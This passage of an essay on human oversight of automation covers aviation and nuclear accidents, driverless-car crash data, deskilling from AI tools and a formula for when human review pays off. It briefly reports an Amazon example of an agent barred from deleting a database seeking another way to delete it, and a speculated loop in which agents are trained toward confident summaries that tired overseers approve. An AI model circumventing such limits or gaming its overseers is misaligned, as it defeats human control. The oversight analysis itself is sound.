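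According to Amazon, only one of the March incidents involved AI. An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, an error of commission in the terms of the flight experiments. Amazon again called it user error, but added that its own systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. It then updated its internal guidance. This response is much closer to how Fitts and Jones dealt with cockpit errors than to removing the engineer.

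In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, criticised the practice of having people approve an agent's actions. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, Brandwine believes these people do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and soon a poor one. Brandwine compared them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real emergency. The comparison is apt, but it also suggests a different remedy, because a hospital with this problem would try to reduce the false alarms and would still want a nurse to answer the real ones.

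Brandwine's remedy is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity in Amazon's records, linked to the employee it works for, and the person who deployed an agent answers for any outage it causes. Amazon also limits what each agent may do. An employee can therefore be responsible for an action they had no chance to stop, which is close to the blaming of front-line staff that Green warns about. This is fair only if the employee can foresee what the agent will do. That is doubtful, because in Brandwine's own example an agent that has been told it may not delete a database may look for another way to delete it.

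Amazon's reviews are a different kind of check from the one Brandwine criticises. Engineers change critical systems far less often than users answer an agent's prompts, and they can take time over each change. Mistakes in those systems are also very expensive. Canadian Occupational Safety cites a report that the outage of 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. A company that cared only about cost would drop a frequent check that catches little and add a rare one where a single error could be ruinous, whatever it thought of human reliability in general.

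Anthropic and Amazon both described people as fallible, but one reduced a human check while the other added one. Cost and speed therefore explain their decisions better than the portrayal of people as error-prone does. Companies can also reduce human checks for speed alone, without mentioning human error. The Next Web reports that Google's AI agents now handle routine cybersecurity work at machine speed, while people oversee them without approving each action.

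### Whether seeing human error makes people prefer machines

Company documents contain the reasons a company chose to publish, which may differ from the reasons it acted on. Experiments can isolate the effect of a belief about people, but most have studied members of the public.

In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021), Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli asked people about decisions that had produced unequal results by gender or race. Participants were less likely to see bias, and less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory, when an algorithm had made the decision than when a person had. They believed that an algorithm applies the same rules to everyone and ignores who is being judged.

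*Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (2022), by Arthur Jago and Kristin Laurin, reports seven studies of how people compare algorithms with human evaluators. People tended to assume that algorithms discriminate less than humans because they thought of algorithms as more accurate and less emotional. When people expected that they might face discrimination, they became more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them, even though an algorithm that learns from biased human decisions can repeat that bias.

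People also become less willing to rely on a machine when they see its mistakes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and had therefore seen it err, were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better than the human. If people judge by whichever errors they see, a record that contains only human errors should push them towards automation.

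These studies make the second link plausible, but their participants were not designing anything. A job applicant who fears a prejudiced interviewer may prefer an algorithm and still want a person to be able to correct it. Professional designers must also consider budgets, test results and customers.

A direct test would give one group of designers a report on overseers' mistakes and a second group the same report plus cases in which overseers had prevented harm. Both groups would design a control for the same system, and researchers would compare how much power each design left to the overseer. Without such an experiment, the claim that portraying overseers as error-prone affects design rests on individual cases and indirect evidence.

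Portraying overseers as error-prone could also affect them directly, without any change to the product. In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. People generally used the automatic controllers when they trusted them more than their own ability, and took manual control when they trusted themselves more. An overseer who keeps hearing that people are unreliable may therefore intervene less, even if the machine has not improved. The physicians in the heart-sound trial fit this pattern, since they lost confidence in their own judgement while their unaided accuracy held up.

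Lower confidence is sometimes an improvement, however. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), Gaole He and colleagues studied 249 people who solved logic problems with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice too little. A tutorial helped them judge their ability more accurately and use the advice better, but it may have led people who had underestimated themselves to use the advice less well. A general warning about human error could have the same mixed effect on a team of overseers.

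## What operators add when a system fails in an unexpected way

An operator who stops few of a system's routine errors may still be worth keeping for failures that nobody planned for. This is the main argument for keeping airline pilots, and it holds only if experienced people can handle situations they have never practised. In serious accidents, operators have sometimes done so and sometimes made things much worse.

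### Routine and adaptive expertise

Long experience does not always prepare people for new problems. *Two Courses of Expertise* explains this by distinguishing routine experts from adaptive experts (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984; researchers usually cite their 1986 book chapter of the same title). Routine experts carry out a procedure quickly and accurately, but only while conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedure works, so they can change it or invent another when conditions change.

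Their examples come from growing plants. An amateur gardener can raise African violets for years in a greenhouse that controls temperature and humidity without ever learning what the plants need. A farmer deals with different weather every year and gradually learns how crops respond to it. When the weather is unusual or a disease strikes, the farmer has some understanding to reason from.

Hatano and Inagaki proposed that highly standardised work is unlikely to produce adaptive experts, because it gives people no reason to vary what they do. They called this speculation and acknowledged that there was little evidence for it. If they were right, supervising a very steady automated system is also unlikely to produce adaptive experts, and an employer can't assume that years of service have prepared a supervisor for an unfamiliar failure.

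It is also hard to tell who has adaptive expertise. Some researchers use questionnaires, such as one Frank Fisher and Penelope Peterson designed for engineering students in 2001, which record how adaptable people believe they are. Others set unfamiliar problems and score the answers. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Barbara Koslowski gave restaurant managers and business consultants new problems about running restaurants. The consultants did better, despite having no experience of restaurant work. Barnett and Koslowski credited the variety of the consultants' experience, but consulting firms may have hired people who were already good at such problems. The study also didn't test how people perform when lives are at stake.

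Flight simulators come closer to a real emergency. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies they had trained for, sometimes in the familiar form and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions, but less appropriately and less consistently to the unexpected ones. The experiment did not test how pilots handle a failure that has no procedure. Researchers can use an invented failure of that kind only once with each pilot, because after that it is no longer new.

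### How experienced people recognise a situation

In the 1980s, Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they rarely compared options. He concluded that they usually recognised a situation as a familiar type, so they knew which signs to watch, what to expect next and what response would probably work. They then imagined carrying out that response. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted it or considered the next one that came to mind.

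In one of Klein's cases, a rescue team had to lift a semi-conscious woman from the supports of a road sign. The commander first thought of a rescue harness, but pictured the lift and realised it would bend her back dangerously. The commander rejected a second harness for a similar reason, then thought of a ladder belt, pictured it working, and chose it.

Recognition can also reveal that something does not fit. Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The fire did not die down as expected, and the room was too hot for a fire that size. The lieutenant ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant had not worked out that the main fire was in the basement, but knew enough about ordinary kitchen fires to stop trusting the first explanation.

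That first explanation is less useful when a failure resembles nothing the operator has seen. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, argues that pilots then need "sensemaking", which means forming and testing possible explanations of what they observe. Sensemaking takes concentration, which stress quickly weakens. Mohrmann adds that airlines have achieved much of their safety by training pilots to follow procedures, but that this training can discourage them from questioning assumptions when no procedure fits.

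### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. Among other things, these units report the angle at which the wing meets the air, called the angle of attack, which the flight-control computers need to keep the aircraft from stalling.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how the software failed. When one of its three readings jumped away from the other two, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single false spike but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. When such spikes occurred, the computers pushed the nose down, throwing people against the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The accident injured at least 119 people, 12 seriously.

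The crew had two minutes between the first false data and the first dive. They were getting warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and others that it was flying too fast. The captain saw that the display on the first officer's side and the standby instruments were steady, and flew by those. The crew could have prevented the dive only by switching off part of the faulty unit, which no message or procedure called for. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) considered it unreasonable to expect them to work this out in time. When the nose dropped, the captain pulled back on the control stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

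The pilots therefore neither prevented the dive nor cut the computers' command short. They helped by recovering without overcorrecting, which could have hurt more people, and by landing at the nearest suitable airport. The captain flew by hand for the rest of the flight. The working autopilot would have disconnected itself in each dive, so someone had to be able to take over. But the ATSB judged that this software flaw was very unlikely to cause anything worse than it did, so the flight is weaker evidence of pilots saving an aircraft than it first appears.

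In December 2008 another Qantas crew encountered the same fault. By then engineers understood the failure and Airbus had issued a procedure, so the crew needed only routine expertise. They switched off the faulty part in 28 seconds.

### Qantas 32

Two years later an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore with 469 people on board. Debris tore through the left wing, causing a fuel leak and cutting wiring, but the autopilot still worked. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) describes a cockpit computer that listed one failure after another, each with its own procedure.

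The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew circled near the airport while they worked through the list, which took about 50 minutes. The computer could detect individual faults but had no way to inspect the wing. One pilot went into the cabin to look at it and saw the leak. When later messages concerned the fuel system, the crew chose not to transfer any more fuel because they doubted that the system was intact.

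The crew also questioned a calculation. The landing software first gave no result for the available runway. The crew had entered the aircraft's maximum permitted landing weight, although it weighed 41 tonnes more. The software added a safety margin for each of nine failed systems at or below the maximum weight, but added the margin only once above it. When the crew entered the true weight, the software predicted that they would stop with 100 metres to spare. They tested how the aircraft handled at landing speeds and landed safely.

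The crew mostly followed procedures, though these decisions look like adaptive expertise. Flight Safety Foundation quotes the ATSB's finding that they acted "in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices". Five pilots were in the cockpit, more than usual, but the ATSB thought the captain and first officer would probably have responded similarly without the others. The ATSB also compared the crew's behaviour with a published list of nine teamwork skills, including adaptability, and rated them a competent team. The investigators already knew that everyone had survived, which may have influenced that rating.

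### Three Mile Island and Überlingen

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor system. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. Within minutes the operators cut back the flow, because a gauge showed water rising in a tank called the pressuriser and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. But steam in the reactor was pushing the water up, while the reactor itself was running short of water.

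The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Falling pressure and a hot pipe beyond the valve pointed to a leak, but the valve had leaked slightly for weeks and the operators were used to high temperatures there. More than two hours passed before anyone shut a backup valve, and about half of the core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

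The operators had full authority and plenty of time, but they applied a rule that was sound in normal running, which is how routine expertise fails. The failure also had a precedent. In 1977, a valve stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the cooling. They discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, while their reactor was running at low power, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

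In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course above Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance system on their aircraft instructed them to climb, while the same system on the cargo jet instructed its crew to descend. Both planes descended, because the Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the system. The planes collided just over half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

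The controller was working alone at two screens and noticed the danger late. The controller did not know that the two automatic systems were exchanging data directly and had coordinated their instructions. German investigators found that the official guidance on which instruction to follow was incomplete and partly contradictory. Aviation authorities later stated explicitly that pilots must follow the automatic instruction.

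### Flight controls that pilots can and cannot overrule

Aircraft makers disagree about whether the pilot or the computer should prevail in such conflicts. In normal operation, the computers on an Airbus fly-by-wire (electronically controlled) airliner prevent the pilot from exceeding set limits on bank, pitch and angle of attack. On a Boeing 777, a pilot can exceed similar limits by pushing or pulling hard enough. Airbus's approach lets a pilot who is about to hit a mountain pull the stick all the way back without fear of stalling. Boeing's lets a pilot override the limits in an emergency where the limits are the problem.

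False data can make a "hard" limit dangerous, as in Qantas 72, but a crew can sometimes disable the limit if they know which equipment to switch off. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions over Spain. The computers relied on the two that agreed and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off by holding the stick back. They later removed the protection by switching off a data unit.

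The power to overrule a system is little use to a pilot who does not understand what it is doing. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software that relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor could repeatedly push the nose down, and Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 it pushed the nose down on a Lion Air flight with an extra pilot in the cockpit. The crew used two switches to cut off the automatic adjustment and landed safely. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft and met the same fault. They had the same authority to cut off the adjustment but did not use the switches, and all 189 people on board died.

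Many US F-16 fighters divide control differently. Since 2014, they have had a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It acts so late that a conscious pilot would normally have reacted already, and the pilot can override it. In 2016 it recovered an aircraft whose student pilot had blacked out in a hard turn. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. Most of them were unconscious or disoriented, so the system took over when they could exercise little judgement.

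Accident statistics don't show whether hard or soft limits are safer, because analysts usually put the Boeing 777 in the same generation as Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, and these aircraft also differ in age, routes and training.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Was the automation right? | Time available | Independent evidence | Guidance for this failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | No, it acted on false data | Two minutes before the first dive | Two steady sets of instruments | None |
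| Qantas 32 | Mostly, but it could not see all the damage | About 50 minutes for the procedures alone | View of the wing, handling checks | Separate procedures for each fault |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Over two hours | Pressure and pipe temperature, which operators misread | None that operators recognised as fitting |
| Überlingen | Yes | About half a minute | Little that the crew could check in time | Contradictory |

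Independent evidence made more difference than time. The Qantas 72 captain could compare a suspect display with two others, and the Qantas 32 crew could look at the wing. Time also helped the Qantas 32 crew, but the operators at Three Mile Island spent theirs acting on a false explanation. They had evidence against it, which they explained away.

Both people and software can fail in unfamiliar situations. The Qantas 72 software failed because its designers had not foreseen that pattern of false data. The automatic systems at Three Mile Island and Überlingen faced emergencies they were built for, a loss of cooling water in the first case and two converging aircraft in the second. An operator therefore has more reason to overrule a system when its inputs look false or the situation is outside what its designers expected than when a protective system is responding to the danger it was built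 for. To tell these cases apart in the moment, operators need evidence that does not come from the system they doubt.

### Why famous accidents give no success rate

In these cases people helped twice and did harm twice, but the cases can't show how often people help in general. They are well known because they were dramatic, and a different selection could give almost any success rate. Holbrook's ratio of 157,000 interventions per accident can't give the rate for emergencies either, because it mixes them with routine malfunctions.

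The history of the Qantas 72 fault shows how operators' successes can go unnoticed. The same unit had failed in the same way in 2006. The crew on that flight noticed an intermittent warning light after half an hour and switched off the faulty part, and the flight continued normally. They recorded the fault in the technical log. The airline did not investigate further, which the ATSB thought reasonable because the failure had seemed minor. If no one had been hurt in 2008, few people outside the airline would have heard of the fault.

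Calculating a rate would require counting every comparable failure, including the ones crews handled quietly, and estimating what would have happened without the crews, which can't be determined from a safe landing.

### Driverless cars

For cars, researchers can compare crash rates with and without a human driver. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance, while its cars had three, or 95% fewer. Its cars also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

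The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusted them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes causing any injury, it also adjusted for the roughly one in three that people don't report to the police.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a similar reduction in injuries, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the rate was 68% lower. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the driverless cars had a slightly higher rate than human drivers, but the sample was small.

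Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the institute's warning that patchy US data make accurate comparisons difficult. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars stay on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that the figures do not adjust for time of day and that its cities have no appreciable snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers, and nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three deaths would occur over this distance, which is too few to compare with confidence.

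Even so, removing the driver has very probably reduced injuries on these roads, which contradicts any general claim that outcomes get worse when people lose control. But the figures compare driverless vehicles with human drivers, so they do not show whether a supervisor able to override the vehicle would reduce crashes further or cause new ones.

Waymo's cars still rely on remote staff for guidance when the software can't determine what to do. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that some stopped in the road to wait for a reply, blocking traffic. An airliner at 37,000 feet can't stop and wait for help, as a car usually can, so Waymo's record is a poor guide to whether airlines could safely do without pilots.

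## How less practice weakens the ability to intervene

Automation makes pilots less able to handle the rare emergencies they are on board for, because it takes over the routine flying that keeps them in practice.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained the problem using industrial plants and cockpits. She starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. The designer also automates only the tasks they know how to automate, leaving the operators with what may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job.

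Most of the operators' remaining work is watching the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it works faster and weighs more factors than they can. They can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, even though the company may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task.

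Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, a once-experienced operator may overshoot too, and then struggle to tell whether the plant has a fault or their last adjustment was wrong. They also lack a current sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get this sense, but an emergency may leave no time for that. Something has usually gone wrong by the time operators take over, so they need more skill than usual, but lack of practice has left them with less.

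Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation of operators would never learn those skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this problem in medicine "never-skilling", to distinguish it from deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already has.

### What airline pilots forget

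In a 1971 study, researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. But airline pilots who use automation don't stop flying, so *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

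The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. On the arrival, without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots which way to steer, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes and 7 of 48 assigned speeds. With the autopilot on, they missed one altitude and four speeds, and the differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised flying without these aids.

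The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer, which follows the planned route from point to point. Only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude. Nearly all could still tune and fly to a radio beacon, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. They made the serious errors when they failed to check where they were and what had to happen next. All had learned to navigate this way, but none still practised it.

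The researchers also secretly disabled the instrument failure warnings and then made instruments fail. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the others, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. The Qantas 72 captain decided which displays to trust by comparing suspect instruments with others.

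Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before they began using automation or compare them with pilots who had kept in practice, so the results show which skills were weak but not how much skill the pilots had lost. Pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in training did no better when the instruments failed. The more often pilots' thoughts drifted from the flight, the more navigation errors they tended to make (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that pilots lose skill when they stop following what the automation does, but easily distracted pilots might navigate badly even if they had lost no skill.

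### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A study of Polish doctors did include a measurement from before AI was introduced. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four clinics that, in late 2021, introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics then used the tool on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

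Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and exposure to AI remained a significant factor after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the clinics' work had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this heavier workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than before they had the tool. Busier doctors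 or different patients could have lowered detection with or without AI, but it may also be that the tool only partly made up for lost skill.

The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the study showed no sign that doctors were missing more of the growths that matter most. Budzyń and colleagues later said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that it could not settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study.

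A trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Their rates before and after using AI did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

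The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a fall of about five points among them, close to the Polish result.

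Other studies give little sign of deskilling. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists, doctors who perform these examinations, for three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary experience could have affected these results. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. This is evidence against never-skilling, but it comes from only six doctors.

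### How a poor takeover counts against the operator

Suppose an engineer automates a plant's routine adjustments because the operators sometimes get them wrong. Years later the automatic controller fails, an out-of-practice operator takes over and overcorrects, and the accident report lists operator error. Another engineer reads the report and automates the next task. The report is accurate, but readers can't tell from it whether the operator could never do the job or used to do it well.

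Operators can look worse even if they lose no skill, because automation changes which problems reach them. Suppose they get 1% of 90 easy problems wrong each year and 20% of 10 hard ones, for an overall failure rate of about 3%. Once a computer handles the easy problems, the operators' failure rate rises to 20%. Any loss of practice will raise it further.

Mohrmann describes a loop of this kind in aviation. Automation isolates crews from what the aircraft is doing, which leads to new kinds of error, and efforts to reduce those errors lead to more automation. Researchers have measured only parts of the loop.

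| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Designers automate tasks because they distrust operators | Some company documents cite human error, alongside cost and speed |
| Operators get less practice | The survey of 747 pilots measured this: none still practised navigating by radio beacon |
| Operators lose skill | The 1971 study measured this after a complete break from flying; the results for doctors who use AI conflict |
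| Operators take over badly | Simulator tests show this, but without a comparison group that had kept in practice |
| Investigators record operator error | Accident reports often do so, but the totals don't show how many errors came from lack of practice |
| Designers respond by automating more | No direct measurement |

The loop is not always harmful. If the computer does each newly automated task better than the operators did, accidents will fall even as the operators' record gets worse.

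### Whether supervising AI agents erodes skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents cause a similar decline in their users, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue a goal with the agent, approve its actions and follow a record of plans and explanations that the agent produces faster than anyone can review. They resort to shortcuts and do less of the work that would keep them able to judge the agent.

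Their evidence for the shortcuts is fairly direct. In one study they cite, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Their evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct and includes research on other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither this evidence nor Anthropic's experiment with planted commands shows that months of supervising agents lowers a person's catch rate. In the experiment, testers who caught fewer commands late in a session may simply have been tired.

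Mitchell and colleagues also describe a second loop, but only as a potential one. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and a tired user may approve anything that reads smoothly. Training could then reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users even less careful. Research showing that people prefer chatbots that agree with them makes this plausible, but approving an agent's actions is a different task from rating a conversation.

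Their recommendations go further than this evidence. They want users to regularly do the work without AI, and employers to drop output targets that discourage careful review and choose overseers who don't benefit when an output is approved. One new proposal is to track whether an agent's writing style changes as its user tires. They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes. Bainbridge's paper also gives a reason to be cautious about planting errors, since operators may stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. A reader could accept that skills fade and still doubt that these measures would preserve them.

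### The moral crumple zone

Bainbridge called the job of monitoring an automated plant "very boring but very responsible", and noted that it gives operators no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that responsibility requires. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how such operators can take the blame after an accident for the failure of a system over which they had little control. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

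One of Elish's cases is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. They made mistakes, but French investigators also found that they had no training in flying by hand at that altitude. Nearly all of the pilots Casner and colleagues tested also reached the stall warning when their airspeed readings failed. Blaming only the crew leaves out the people who decided how pilots would train and how the cockpit would work.

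A later case fits the idea less well, because the safety driver had working brakes and was partly responsible. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, which left one person doing the kind of uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought nobody could sustain. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

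Elish chose cases that illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators take more than their share of the blame.

### When lost skill does not matter

Losing a skill is harmless if nobody will need it again. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who spend less effort searching every image for polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent, impaired or misleading.

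Bainbridge identified cases in which operators do not need to take over. If a plant can be shut down simply and cheaply, it should shut down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, even a well-practised operator will be too slow, so engineers need a reliable automatic response. If they can't build one and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Operators' skill matters most when the process can't simply stop and a person has time to intervene, as on many flights.

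In those cases, the harm from lost skill depends on how often the system fails. Suppose pilots who keep in practice would save the aircraft in 90% of takeovers, and pilots who don't would save it in 60%. If one flight in 100,000 needs a takeover, there will be 100 takeovers in 10 million flights, and 30 more aircraft will be lost if pilots are out of practice. If only one flight in 10 million needs a takeover, 0.3 more will be lost on average. If practising manual flying on real flights would cause one crash over those 10 million flights, it would be worthwhile with the first system but not with the second. Practising in simulators avoids that risk but costs money.

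This calculation requires a good estimate of how often the system will fail, which is hard to get when failures are rare or conditions change. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that the case for dropping oversight of AI agents relies on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated. As a system becomes more reliable, its operators can also lose their skills long before it can do without them. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

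The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that the risk to oversight rises as AI becomes more capable. But a more capable system also makes fewer errors for overseers to miss. If its error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the overseer's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the share of outputs with an uncaught error falls from 2% to 0.6%. Total harm would rise only if the uncaught errors became more than three times as harmful on average.

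## How to work out whether a human override adds value

Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how often the system errs, how well the overseer can tell its wrong outputs from its right ones, and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used similar quantities in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures. A similar calculation shows when a person should review a machine's outputs.

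### The gain from reviewing a case

The calculation compares review with accepting every output. It needs six quantities:

- e, the system's error rate
- d, the overseer's catch rate
- f, the overseer's false-override rate
- L, the loss from a missed error
- M, the loss from a false override
- c, the cost of reviewing one case

gain per case = e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·M − c

The first term is the harm the overseer prevents by correcting errors. The second is the harm from false overrides, which can happen only in the share 1 − e of cases that the system gets right.

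The formula assumes that the overseer replaces every caught error with the right answer. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. But a doctor may rightly reject a tool's diagnosis and then choose another wrong one, in which case the override adds no value.

Suppose an overseer with a catch rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 2% reviews 1,000 cases. Review costs nothing (c = 0), and a false override costs 1.

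| System's error rate | Loss from a missed error | Errors fixed | Errors created | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 20 of 50 | 19 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 4 of 10 | about 20 | about −16 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 of 10 | about 20 | about 20 |

With the 5% system, the gain is so small that almost any time or money spent on review would outweigh it. With the 1% system, the same overseer creates about five errors for each one they fix. Review is still worthwhile if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override. That could be true if a false override leads to a second scan and a missed error leaves a bleed untreated.

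The example keeps d and f the same for both systems. In practice, people tend to check a reliable system less, so their catch rate would probably be lower with the better system. L should also be the average loss from only the errors the overseer catches. An overseer who corrects spelling but misses wrong doses may have a high catch rate but add very little value.

### Why better systems need more selective overseers

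If review costs nothing, it breaks even when the two remaining terms are equal, e·d·L = (1 − e)·f·M. Rearranging gives the ratio of catch rate to false-override rate that an overseer has to exceed:

d / f = (1 − e)/e × M/L

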